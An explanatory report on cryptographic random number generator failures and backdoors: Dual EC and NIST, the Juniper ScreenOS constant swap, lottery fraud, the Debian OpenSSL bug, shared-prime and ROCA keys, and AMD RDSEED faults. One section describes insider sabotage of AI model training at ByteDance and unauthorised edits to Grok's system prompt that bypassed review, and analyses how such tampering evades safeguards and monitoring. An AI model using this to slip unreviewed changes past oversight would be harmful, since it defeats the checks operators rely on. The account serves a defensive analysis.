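Richard George, the former NSA official who questioned whether the attack was practical, has offered an innocent explanation. He said in his 2014 talk that the NSA wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to use their own parameters. He has also said that he never heard of a "proven weakness" linked to the NSA, "just innuendo". The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* notes that this statement is not a denial, and quotes an anonymous member of a standards committee as saying that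 none of the members believed the innuendo theory.

George's account could explain why the NSA wanted Dual EC in the standard. But it is hard to reconcile with a payment to make the algorithm a commercial default, or with a certification rule that prohibited other parameters. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the payment, the rule, or its instructions to Johnson.

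### Withdrawal, review and new rules

Within a week of the news reports, NIST recommended that everyone stop using Dual EC. It removed the algorithm from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. Even then, NIST cited only concerns that Dual EC "might contain a weakness" that attackers could exploit.

In 2014 NIST's advisory committee recruited seven outside experts to examine what had happened. Federal law barred them from issuing a joint verdict, so they wrote separate reports. NIST's staff told them that the agency had relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, dismissed outside criticism and kept poor records. The staff also said Dual EC had a determined champion on the drafting committee. According to Felten, nobody on NIST's staff at the time was an expert in elliptic curves.

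Staff also admitted that they had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

The experts praised NIST's openness, and Vint Cerf of Google thought its staff were probably too hard on themselves. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. He had not examined the internal documents, and the NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release.

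By then, NIST had begun to require each standard to acknowledge all NSA contributions and authorship. In early 2015, Kelsey described further changes that NIST planned to make:

- It would list every coauthor as a coauthor.
- It would consider NSA-designed algorithms only after public review and analysis.
- It would publish all formal comments and respond to each one publicly.
- It would keep drafts, notes and internal analyses in a more formal system.

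Kelsey doubted that these rules would prevent another Dual EC, and wrote that "mostly they're not enough". He put more hope in independent expertise, a different relationship with the NSA and a change of culture at NIST. Rivest had recommended that NIST have about 40 cryptographers, when it had only a handful. The law still directed NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA, but the advisory committee told it to be ready to reject their advice.

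The current version of the standard, SP 800-90A, has three generators, based on hash functions and block ciphers. NIST completed the wider series in September 2025 with SP 800-90C, which explains how to combine these algorithms with sources of entropy. That month it also invited comments on a second revision of SP 800-90A, which it was still working on in April 2026, according to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026). NIST plans to add a generator based on a newer kind of hash function with output of any length, according to *Building the Future* by atsec, a company that helped develop the generator.

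### Where an ordinary rule would have stopped it

The best opportunity to remove the backdoor came in October 2004, when Kelsey asked about Q. Lipner recommends that NIST refuse any constant whose origin it cannot explain. Under that rule, the NSA would have had to show how it generated Q, or the committee would have had to replace Q. Felten suggests that NIST could have held a public ceremony to choose new random points. Either measure would have removed the backdoor and kept Dual EC in the standard.

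Naming the NSA as the author would have helped outside reviewers, but it would not have been enough, because NIST's own authors knew where Dual EC came from and trusted it partly for that reason. Ellen Richey, a Visa executive who also took part in the review, recommends treating such contributions as a conflict of interest. NIST could then require an independent review and exclude the contributor from the final decision.

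If NIST had been required to resolve every known problem before publication, it would have had to resolve those raised by Ferguson's report in 2005 and the bias papers in 2006. The bias alone should have been decisive, because it violated NIST's own requirements for these generators. No one needed to suspect the NSA to reject Dual EC for its bias, or to insist on fixing it with the repair that would also have disabled the backdoor.

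After publishing the standard, NIST could still have let laboratories certify products that used verifiably random points. It also needed a procedure for emergency withdrawal, which Preneel recommends for every cryptographic standard. NIST kept Dual EC in 2007 because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, though such evidence was unlikely ever to become public. If NIST had considered the possibility of a backdoor enough reason to act, it could have warned users almost six years earlier than it did.

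## What can someone with access to the source code do?

Whoever chose Dual EC's official points may have kept a trapdoor key to them. Someone who can edit a product's source code does not need that key, because they can replace the points with their own. This happened to Juniper Networks, a US company whose NetScreen devices combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between sites such as a branch office and headquarters.

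Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of these devices. Worrall (2015), in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®*, listed two vulnerabilities. One gave an attacker administrative access, and the other let a "knowledgeable attacker" decrypt VPN connections. The company explained little more, so outside researchers reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions going back nearly a decade. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, concluded that the most consequential changes dated from 2008 and that, as far as they knew, Juniper's own engineers had made them.

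### The 2008 changes

ScreenOS 6.1 used X9.31, an older PRNG based on a block cipher. In October 2008, version 6.2 added Dual EC to supply X9.31 with seeds. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and intended only X9.31's output to leave the device. This should have been safe even against someone with the trapdoor key, because the attack needs raw Dual EC output, which they could not have recovered from X9.31's output.

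But X9.31 never ran. ScreenOS collected random numbers in a 32-byte storage area, or buffer, and used a counter to track its position there. In version 6.2, each request for random numbers went as follows:

1. The main routine set the counter to 0 and called a second routine to reseed X9.31.
2. The second routine filled the buffer with 32 bytes of Dual EC output. It copied 8 of them to X9.31 as a seed and the other 24 as a cipher key.
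3. The second routine used the same counter while copying, and left it at 32.
4. The main routine then reached a loop that should have overwritten the buffer with X9.31 output for as long as the counter was below 32. Since the counter was already at 32, the loop ended before it began.
5. The rest of the system read the buffer and received raw Dual EC output.

In version 6.1, the counter belonged to the main routine, so no other routine could change it. Version 6.1 also reseeded X9.31 only once every 10,000 requests, while version 6.2 reseeded it at every request. On the old schedule, the shared counter would have exposed raw output only occasionally.

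Internet Key Exchange (IKE) is the protocol that sets up a VPN connection. As in TLS, each side sends a nonce unencrypted and generates a secret number for deriving the keys. Version 6.2 also lengthened IKE's nonces and began preparing them in advance.

| Feature | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 | Dual EC, meant to feed X9.31 | Someone may hold a trapdoor key |
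| Loop counter | Private to one routine | Shared by two routines | X9.31 does not run after a reseed |
| Reseeding | Every 10,000 requests | Every request | All output is raw Dual EC |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Eavesdroppers see a complete block |
| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | One recorded connection is often enough |

The nonce length determined whether the attack was easy or impractical. With a 20-byte nonce, an attacker would have had to guess 96 bits of the point's x-coordinate. A 32-byte nonce gives an eavesdropper a full 30-byte block and the start of the next, as BSAFE-C did. The IKE standards allow nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, but Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage in going beyond 20.

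Preparing nonces in advance mattered because an attacker who recovers the generator's state can compute later outputs but not earlier ones. The device kept queues of nonces and secret numbers, and it filled the nonce queue first. In a simple configuration, the first four outputs after start-up became nonces and the next two became secret numbers. The first connection therefore used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number, and an attacker who recovered the state from output 1 could run the generator forward to output 5. Anyone reading the main IKE code, however, would conclude that the device generated the secret number before the nonce, an order that would have protected a connection that an eavesdropper saw in isolation.

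It is hard to see what Juniper gained from Dual EC. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier paper from the same project by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, reports that Dual EC was roughly 125 times slower than X9.31. It also reports that Juniper never sought government certification for its Dual EC generator. Juniper could not have obtained certification with its own Q anyway, because the rules required the NSA's points.

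### The 2012 change

Someone altered the source code before Juniper released version 6.3.0r12 in August 2012. They replaced the x-coordinate of Q and the output that the device's self-test expected from Dual EC. Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the "unauthorized code" behind the decryption flaw was hardly code, since the intruder had changed only these values. Before the change, only people who knew the trapdoor key for Juniper's Q, if there were any, could decrypt the traffic. Afterwards, presumably only the intruder could.

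By April 2013, ScreenOS also contained a hidden master password, which accounted for the other vulnerability in Juniper's announcement.

In October 2013, after NIST had advised against Dual EC, Juniper published a note assuring customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed Dual EC's output through X9.31. Both statements were false by then. Juniper had been shipping the intruder's Q for more than a year, and X9.31 had not run in the default configuration for five years. The note described Juniper's intended design, and apparently nobody had checked it against the product.

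To test their explanation, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed firmware containing a Q whose trapdoor key they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection, recorded the traffic and decrypted each connection using only its own packets.

The test had some limits. One of the three configurations mixes a shared password into the keys. The researchers knew this password, but a real attacker would have had to guess it. The attack also fails against a little-used IKE mode in which each side encrypts its nonce. The researchers did not have to forge Juniper's digital signature on the firmware, because their device had no certificate for checking it. The 2012 intruder did not have to forge it either, because Juniper shipped the altered code in its official releases.

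### Why the tests and the certification missed it

Juniper had followed the standard advice of the time. It chose a NIST-approved algorithm, checked it with test vectors and put a second generator behind it as a precaution.

The test vectors did not expose the new Q because the intruder could edit the stored answer to match it. Such a test catches accidental damage, but not changes by someone who controls both the code and the answer. Test vectors for X9.31 would not have revealed the older flaw either, because they check that the algorithm computes correctly when a program calls it, not that any program calls it.

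FIPS validation should have caught this, because ScreenOS was certified as using X9.31, but the accredited laboratory did not notice that the generator never ran. Some government-required safety checks, which looked for repeated X9.31 output, were also skipped because they were inside the same unused loop. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that laboratories could use coverage analysis, which records the parts of a program that run during a test. They also propose tools that trace every random output back to an approved cryptographic function. Either method could have found the counter problem without anyone suspecting Dual EC.

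No one could have discovered the new Q by examining the output. Dual EC's slight bias was little help even in showing that a device used Dual EC. The known test counts how many points on the curve match each block of output. Checkoway and colleagues generated two million blocks with Dual EC and two million at random, and found an average of 65,536.78 matches for Dual EC and 65,536.02 for random data, with a standard deviation of about 256 in both cases. An observer would need tens or hundreds of thousands of connections to distinguish Dual EC from random data.

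However, a small programming error in ScreenOS made its Dual EC output much easier to recognise. The error dropped leading zeros, so the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. In a random nonce, each of these bytes has a 1 in 256 chance of being zero, so a set of 500 random nonces has only about a 2% chance of containing no zero in either position. The researchers present this as a way for an eavesdropper to find vulnerable devices, but an auditor could also have used it to show that X9.31 was not processing the output, contrary to Juniper's note. The auditor could not have used it to detect that someone had replaced Q, because the error was present both before and after the 2012 change.

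### Code that a reviewer can understand

Checkoway and colleagues conclude that cryptographic code must be "locally auditable", meaning that a reader can understand what a function or module does by reading it alone. ScreenOS broke this rule in several places. One routine changed another's loop counter, the same buffer held both the seed material and the finished output, and the queues reversed the apparent order of nonces and secret numbers.

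The researchers' own experience supports the rule. After Juniper's announcement, several experienced people studied the main routine knowing that it probably contained a bug, and still missed the shared counter. Willem Pinckaers, another researcher, eventually found it and posted it on Twitter. A reviewer at Juniper or at a testing laboratory would have had less reason to look so hard. FIPS rules may have made matters worse. Checkoway and colleagues note that these rules conflict with local auditability to the extent that they require different parts of a program to share data.

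Clear code would have exposed the counter but not the new Q. A reviewer cannot tell just by looking at a long constant whether it came from Juniper or from an intruder. They need either a public calculation that reproduces it or a trustworthy older copy to compare it with. Juniper has never explained how it generated its original Q, so an older copy was the only option.

Good design can also limit the damage when a review fails. The researchers recommend hashing random numbers before sending them as nonces, or using separate generators for nonces and keys, as the IETF suggests for TLS. With either measure, an eavesdropper would not have seen raw output from the generator that produced the keys.

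### Taking over someone else's backdoor

Some governments want technology companies to build in "exceptional access" for law enforcement, for example through key escrow. The NSA calls a capability that only it can use "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". In 1993 the NSA introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted each message key a second time under a key known to the US government. Critics of such schemes have mostly warned that someone could steal the government's keys. Juniper's case shows another danger. The intruder replaced the public value that determined which key worked, so they did not have to steal one.

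Checkoway and colleagues argue that an attacker can add secret decryption much more easily to a product that already has an access mechanism. Without one, the attacker generally has to make many invasive changes, each of which increases the risk of discovery. Green makes the same argument in Cryptography Engineering, where he writes that the intruders could "simply walk in and change the drapes".

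The 2008 design let whoever chose Q read the traffic, so the argument does not depend on the purpose of Juniper's original Q. Nobody has shown that the original Q gave anyone access. If Juniper chose it randomly and nobody knew the trapdoor key, the intruder took over a weakness rather than a working backdoor.

Someone who can edit source code can also do harm without Dual EC. The hidden master password, for example, required no existing weakness. But researchers identified it soon after Juniper's announcement, and anyone who knew it could use it. Logging in with it also left a small record that a skilled attacker could delete. The new Q left no record on the device, and only someone with the matching trapdoor key could use it.

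### Who did it

After saying little for years, Juniper answered questions in July 2020 from Senator Ron Wyden and other members of Congress, who had called its experience a "valuable case study about the dangers of backdoors". In its reply, Juniper Networks (2020) attributed the intrusions to "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to review and change the source code. It stated that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Dual EC may well have played no part in how the hackers got into Juniper's network, but it clearly helped them afterwards, since without it they could not have broken the encryption by changing one constant.

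Three months later, Reuters reported that investigators had concluded that the Chinese government was responsible (republished by Claims Journal as *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products*, 2020). Its two sources, who were familiar with the case, would not describe the evidence. Reuters also revealed a 2016 message in which Juniper told a security researcher that it had added Dual EC because of a "customer requirement".

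The most detailed account is Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). It names the hackers as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. In 2012, Juniper discovered that hackers had stolen a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper did not realise that they soon returned, reached a server where it prepared new versions for release, and changed Q. The company detected another intrusion in 2014, but treated both intrusions as attempts to steal trade secrets and played them down to the FBI and the Defense Department.

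China's foreign ministry said it was arbitrary to make such accusations without conclusive evidence. Bloomberg dates the master password to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in firmware from April 2013. The firmware is better evidence than people's recollections, though the researchers warn that the release dates in their sources do not match exactly.

Three Juniper employees and a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that the customer behind the requirement was the US Department of Defense. They said the department made Dual EC a condition for some future contracts, and that Juniper agreed even though its engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. This fits the 2016 message but does not explain Juniper's choice of Q. If the aim was to let the NSA listen in, replacing the NSA's Q would have prevented that, unless the agency also knew the trapdoor key for the replacement.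 The public does not know who generated Juniper's Q or whether anyone kept the key, and there is no public evidence that the shared counter was deliberate.

The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the incident. It later said it could not find the report, according to Claims Journal.

Nobody knows how much traffic the hackers read, either. Worrall wrote that Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the vulnerabilities, but Juniper's technical bulletin said customers could not detect whether someone had decrypted their traffic. Juniper's first patch restored its original Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings.

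### Fraud at the lottery

Unlike Juniper's intruders, who had to break in, Eddie Tipton had access to the source code as an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran draws for a group of US state lotteries. He was its information security director and had developed the software in its random number generators.

A ticket bought in Des Moines, Iowa, in December 2010 won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. A trust claimed the prize a year later and withdrew the claim in January 2012, according to Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (2017). The odd claim drew investigators' attention, but they identified the buyer only after they released video and audio from the shop in October 2014. A tip from Maine then led them to Eddie Tipton, whose job barred him from collecting lottery winnings.

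Prosecutors had no copy of the code they believed Tipton had used, and argued that he had installed software that deleted itself. They showed that he had access to the machines on 20 November 2010, that the camera recordings had gaps, and that someone had later wiped the old machines. A jury convicted him in 2015, and an Iowa appeals court ruled that the jury "reasonably could have found" tampering on this circumstantial evidence, according to Courthouse News.

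Much stronger evidence came from a machine that investigators recovered in Wisconsin. According to an investigator's affidavit described in the ABA Journal, someone had installed extra code after a security firm audited the machine. On three days of the year, the code made the machine use an algorithm that Tipton knew. When investigators recreated draws on the machine, they got the original winning numbers. In 2008, a friend of Tipton's had received $2 million from one of these draws.

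In June 2017, Iowa's Supreme Court dismissed the tampering charge because the state had brought it too late, and ordered a new trial on the charge of trying to collect the prize. Tipton pleaded guilty that summer in a wider case, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

Routine testing had little chance of catching this fraud, so Tipton's main difficulty was that someone had to collect the money. The audit was over before the extra code was added, and a test on almost any day of the year would have found a working generator. A clean machine also proved little about earlier draws. Tipton's lawyers wanted to tell the jury that machines from 2011 and 2012 showed no signs of tampering. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the Supreme Court agreed that it had too little bearing on what happened in 2010.

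### Two cases at AI companies

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models in a research project of its commercial technology team. It said that its commercial products and its main large language models were unaffected.

Posts on Chinese social media had described a much larger incident, involving more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. In November 2024 it sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to an internal company notice reported by Chinese media, the interference took place in June and July, and the intern had altered code because he was unhappy with how his team shared its computing resources. He had denied it, according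 to the same notice.

The company had reasons to play down the damage in its public statement and to stress it in court. The lawsuit shows that it considered the loss substantial, but the amount it claimed does not measure the harm. The online figures had no named source.

The second company is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that its operator adds to every conversation. Changing the prompt requires no retraining and can alter the chatbot's behaviour immediately.

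In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval and that the company had reversed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement did not name the person responsible. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

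In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed its own update, which it said had been active for 16 hours, and did not claim that anyone had acted without permission. In both incidents, users could not have told from the posts alone whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake, and had to rely on the company's explanation.

### What exposed each change

| Case | Who had access | What they changed | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
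|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper, 2012 | Hackers who broke into the company | One constant and its test answer | More than three years | An internal code review |
| Hot Lotto | The association's security director | Code active three days a year | Several years | A suspicious claim, a shop recording and a tip |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern, according to the company | Code affecting model training | About two months, according to the company | Not explained in its October statement |
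| Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person who could edit the prompt | Instructions in plain language | Hours | Users who noticed strange replies |

The size of the change had little to do with how long it survived. The new Q and the new Grok instructions were both tiny edits. Grok's replies were bizarre and public, so users noticed within hours, whereas the firewalls worked normally. The Grok incident is therefore poor evidence that AI companies find unauthorised changes quickly. Users might have taken much longer to notice an instruction that slightly favoured one product or political party, because it would have produced no obviously strange replies.

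In three of the cases, the change avoided an existing safeguard. Tipton's code arrived after the audit, the Grok edit bypassed the review process, and Juniper wrote that its attacker had bypassed the measures protecting the integrity of its code. A second reviewer helps only if nobody can release a change without that reviewer's approval. Comparing the running software with the version reviewers approved also helps. This would have exposed the extra code in the Wisconsin lottery machine, as long as the person making the comparison did not work for Tipton.

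Whether someone with the source code could have found the Juniper backdoor by comparing copies depends on where the hackers changed Q. If they changed it only on the release server, as Bloomberg's account suggests, comparing the released software with the engineers' copy would have revealed the change. But Checkoway and colleagues write that the intruders could change the source code repository, the master copy from which engineers work. If they changed Q there, the released software would have matched the master copy. Someone would have had to look through the code's history and ask why a constant that nobody had reason to touch had changed in 2012.

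Publishing Grok's prompts has a similar limit. Outsiders can now read the instructions that xAI says it uses and point out anything odd, but they also need a way to check that the running system uses the same text. This is part of the wider problem of verifying how a provider runs its model.

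## How have software and hardware generators failed without anyone noticing?

Eddie Tipton and the hackers who broke into Juniper weakened random number generators on purpose. In September 2006, a developer of Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, weakened one by accident. For the next 20 months, Debian and several systems built on it, including Ubuntu, drew their cryptographic keys from a list so short that an attacker could compute all of it in advance.

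### Two identical lines

The developer wanted to stop warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. Valgrind had flagged the encryption library OpenSSL for reading memory before anything had been stored there. Debian's wiki page on the bug traces the problem to two identical lines of code. Each line mixed the contents of a buffer into OpenSSL's entropy pool, the internal state from which it computes random numbers.

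One line, in the routine that returns random numbers, mixed in whatever was in the caller's buffer before the routine filled it. OpenSSL did not need this data, so removing the line was harmless. The other line, in the routine that adds entropy to the pool, mixed in the unpredictable data that OpenSSL had collected from the operating system. The developer disabled both lines, and after that none of the operating system's data reached the pool.

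*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that OpenSSL still mixed in the length of the data it had received, but an attacker can usually work that out from the program. It also mixed in the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. The process ID was only meant to stop two copies of a program from producing the same random numbers.

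Process IDs on these systems ran from 1 to 32,767. The results also depended on how the processor stores numbers, and Debian ran on three kinds of processor that differed in this respect. Debian's count of possible random streams is therefore:

(2¹⁵ − 1) process IDs × 3 architectures = 98,301

For a given program, key type, key length and architecture, there were only 32,767 possible keys, or about 15 bits of entropy. Yilek and colleagues found another source of variation in OpenSSL's key-making tool, which looks for a file of saved random data. The tool's behaviour depended on whether the file existed and, if it did not, on the version of OpenSSL. With these three cases, they counted 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys for each key length, or about 18 bits. The file's contents made no difference, because the bug discarded them too.

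Generating all of these keys took hours to days. Someone who had done so could look up a server's public key and immediately find the matching private key.

The bug also exposed some DSA keys that people had made on unaffected machines. Signing once with such a key on an affected machine could reveal the key, because the nonce in the signature was predictable. Debian told users to consider all keys used in this way compromised.

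Luciano Bello discovered the bug, and Weimer (2008) announced it on 13 May in a Debian security advisory.

### How slowly people replaced their keys

Installing the corrected software did not repair existing keys. The operator of a secure website had to make a new key and usually had to get a new certificate, a document in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to the site.

Yilek and colleagues measured how long this took. They started with 59,100 internet addresses that people on the University of California San Diego network had recently contacted over TLS. From 17 May 2008, four days after the announcement, they connected to each address about once a day for 173 days and checked its key against their list of weak ones. Of the 51,838 servers that ever answered, 751 used a weak key at some point.

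By the end of the survey, 507 of these servers had a sound key, 206 still had a weak one and 38 had stopped responding. The researchers reported that 30% remained vulnerable, though these counts give 27%.

In earlier studies of serious software flaws, about half of the affected machines were fixed within 10 to 20 days, and repairs had almost stopped after a month or so. Here repairs were slower but continued for the full six months. Some were probably accidental, since certificates expire after a year or two and operators often make a new key when they renew. The researchers also suggest that delay could be rational. Most browsers did not check whether a certificate had been revoked, so a new certificate did little to stop an attacker from impersonating the site with the old one.

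Certificate authorities see every key they certify, so they were well placed to make owners replace weak ones. But in 24 cases, an authority issued a new certificate for the same weak key. Yilek and colleagues conclude that the authorities either did not always check for weak keys or missed some.

The survey covered sites that people at one American university visited, so its percentages may not hold for the whole internet, but later scans confirm that many weak keys survived. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, reports that in 2013, 31,111 servers still used them for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. In early 2024, Böck found them in hundreds of email-signing systems, including some at Cisco, Oracle and GitHub (*The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*, 2024).

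### Why open source code did not expose the bug sooner

Anyone could have read the altered code, and the developer had even asked about the change on an OpenSSL mailing list, where nobody objected. According to Debian's page, this happened because of a misunderstanding about which list was right for the question, followed by misleading answers.

A reviewer who understood why one line was safe to remove could easily assume, wrongly, that the matching line in the other routine was safe to remove too. To see the difference, they had to know what each routine's buffer contained. The change was also only in Debian's version, so people who studied OpenSSL's own source code never saw it.

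Programs still made valid keys, and connections still succeeded. However, *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) says its author found the problem nearly a year before Bello but did not report it.

A small sample of keys could have revealed the bug. If N keys are equally likely, the chance of at least one duplicate reaches 50% after about 1.18 × √N keys. For N = 32,767, that is about 214 keys of the same kind. A company with a few hundred Debian servers could have found two with the same key by sorting a list of their keys, without reading any code. Apparently few people thought to compare keys that were supposed to be unique.

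Open source did make the clean-up easier. Because the code was public, outsiders could reproduce every weak key, and Debian distributed lists of them so users could check their own.

### Devices that start up with too little entropy

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues made this kind of comparison across the whole internet in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012). They scanned every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, and collected keys from 12.8 million TLS servers and 10.2 million SSH servers.

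The researchers first looked for duplicate keys. About 61% of the TLS servers shared a key with another server, but most of these cases were unrelated to random numbers. For example, large companies use one key on many machines, and some manufacturers put the same default key in every device. The researchers attributed repeated keys on 43,852 TLS servers, or 0.34%, to a lack of entropy.

They then looked for a less obvious kind of repetition. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Nobody can feasibly split a large, well-made N into its primes. But if two keys share one prime, anyone can find it very quickly by using Euclid's method to compute the greatest common divisor of their two values of N.

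Suppose two devices publish 187 and 253. Euclid's method repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after division by the smaller:

253 = 1 × 187 + 66
187 = 2 × 66 + 55
66 = 1 × 55 + 11
55 = 5 × 11 + 0

The last non-zero remainder, 11, is the shared prime. Division then gives the other primes, 17 and 23, and both private keys are broken.

Comparing two full-sized keys takes about 15 microseconds. The researchers had 11 million different keys, or about 60 trillion pairs, so comparing them one pair at a time would have taken 30 years. They instead used a method by Bernstein that multiplies all the keys together and tests each one against the product. This took 1.3 hours on rented computers and cost about $5.

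Researchers recovered the private keys of 64,081 TLS servers (0.50%) and 2,459 SSH servers (0.03%). They recovered the keys of another 105,728 SSH servers, which had reused random numbers across DSA signatures.

Nearly all the affected machines were routers, firewalls, server management cards and similar devices, from 54 manufacturers. The worst case was a set of IBM management cards whose primes all came from a list of nine. Nine primes can make only 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 different pairs, so the 576 cards in the scan shared 36 possible keys. There was little evidence that ordinary websites were at much risk, since only two of the certificates with shared primes came from an authority that browsers trusted, and both had expired.

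### Why the devices shared primes

Many devices generate their keys automatically the first time they start up. They may then have no keyboard, mouse or disk activity to collect entropy from, and some do not even have a working clock.

Heninger and colleagues examined how Linux supplied entropy to its random number generator. Linux collected entropy in one pool but passed none to the generator most programs used until it estimated that the pool contained 192 bits. On an ordinary server, this took 66 seconds, and the SSH software had already requested its seed by then. The researchers then disabled the entropy sources that a simple device would lack and started the machine 1,000 times. The generator's output was entirely predictable when the SSH software requested its seed.

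This explains identical keys but not keys that share only one prime. OpenSSL, which many of the devices used, repeatedly mixed the current time in seconds into its pool while making a key. Two devices that started from the same state would therefore find the same first prime, p. If the clock then moved to the next second at a slightly different point in each device's search for the second prime, q, they would find different values of q. In a sense, the added entropy made matters worse, because two devices with identical keys could impersonate each other, but a single shared prime let any outsider compute both private keys.

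The Linux developers patched the kernel, the core of the operating system, to fix this gap at start-up. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, reports that the 2012 researchers notified dozens of manufacturers, but only a few responded with security advisories.

### Certified smart cards

Some of Taiwan's national identity cards produced weak RSA keys, even though the cards had a hardware random number generator and were advertised as having passed FIPS validation. In 2013, a team that included Bernstein, Lange and Heninger examined more than two million 1024-bit keys from the cards' public database and broke 184 of them.

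Comparing the keys in pairs exposed 103 that shared primes. One prime appeared in 46 keys. It was the first prime after 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰, a number that in binary is two ones followed by 510 zeros. Probably the generator had returned only zeros, and the card's software had set the top two bits and searched upwards for a prime. Other shared primes contained short, repeating patterns of bits. The team used these patterns to guess the primes in another 81 keys that shared none.

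The team could break the keys on fewer than 1 in 10,000 cards. A laboratory that tested a handful of cards would almost certainly have seen only good ones. This failure is therefore easier to excuse than the certification of Juniper's firewalls, where the approved generator never ran on any device. But a simple check on the card for long runs of zeros should have caught the worst keys.

Certification also failed to catch a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon, though the random number generator was not at fault. In October 2017, researchers led by Matúš Nemec and Petr Švenda, of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published an attack called ROCA. It exploited a shortcut in Infineon's software for finding primes. The software did not test random numbers until it found a prime. It built candidates using the formula

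p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes and only k and a are random. This saves time because no candidate is divisible by any of the small primes in M. But it also severely restricts which primes can occur.

In a small version, M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A large prime can leave any of 48 remainders after division by 210. The powers of 65537 leave only 12 of these, so three quarters of all primes can never appear. With the much larger M that Infineon used for 512-bit keys, only about 2⁶² of roughly 2²¹⁶ remainders are possible. Each prime is 256 bits long but has at most about 99 bits of entropy, even if k and a are perfectly random.

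Multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537, so the public key's modulus, N = p × q, also leaves one of the permitted remainders. Anyone can test a public key for this pattern in a fraction of a second, and a sound 512-bit key would match it by chance with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁴.

The researchers estimated that finding the private key would take a single processor core at most about 97 days for a 1024-bit key and 141 years for a 2048-bit key, but an attacker can divide the work among many machines. Infineon's chips were in identity cards, security tokens and laptops. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

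Infineon had kept its code secret, so outsiders discovered the formula only by studying the keys. They collected large numbers of keys from different cards and software libraries and noticed that Infineon's had an unusual distribution.

### Random numbers from the processor

Many modern processors have a built-in generator that programs reach through two instructions. RDSEED supplies values for seeding other generators, while RDRAND supplies the output of an on-chip PRNG that the chip seeds itself. The processor also sets a flag to show whether each request succeeded.

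Several AMD processors have returned bad values. In a 2019 patch for Linux, Lendacky, an AMD engineer, wrote that RDRAND had problems on some older chips because the firmware did not restart it properly after the computer woke from sleep. The patch made these chips report that they lacked the instruction. Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, asked AMD to document exactly what went wrong, since its manual stated that a value was valid whenever the success flag was set. In 2025, Mikhail Paulyshka wrote a similar patch for a different AMD chip on which RDSEED always returned the same number, with all 32 bits set to one.

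A more serious case followed on 16 October 2025, when the programmer Gregory Price reported on the Linux kernel mailing list that AMD's current generation of processors, Zen 5, sometimes returned zero from RDSEED and marked it as a success. He could reproduce this reliably by making many requests while other programs used memory heavily, and more than 10% of the "successful" values were then zero. A truly random 32-bit value should be zero about once in 4.3 billion times. If one value in ten is zero, the min-entropy of each 32-bit value is only −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits.

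AMD (2025) confirmed the fault in a bulletin a week later and rated its severity 7.2 out of 10. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the RDSEED instruction but not the 64-bit form. Until fixes arrived, AMD recommended using the 64-bit form, hiding RDSEED from programs or treating every zero as a failure. It released the first fixes, for some server processors, on 28 October, and fixes for other products through November and December.

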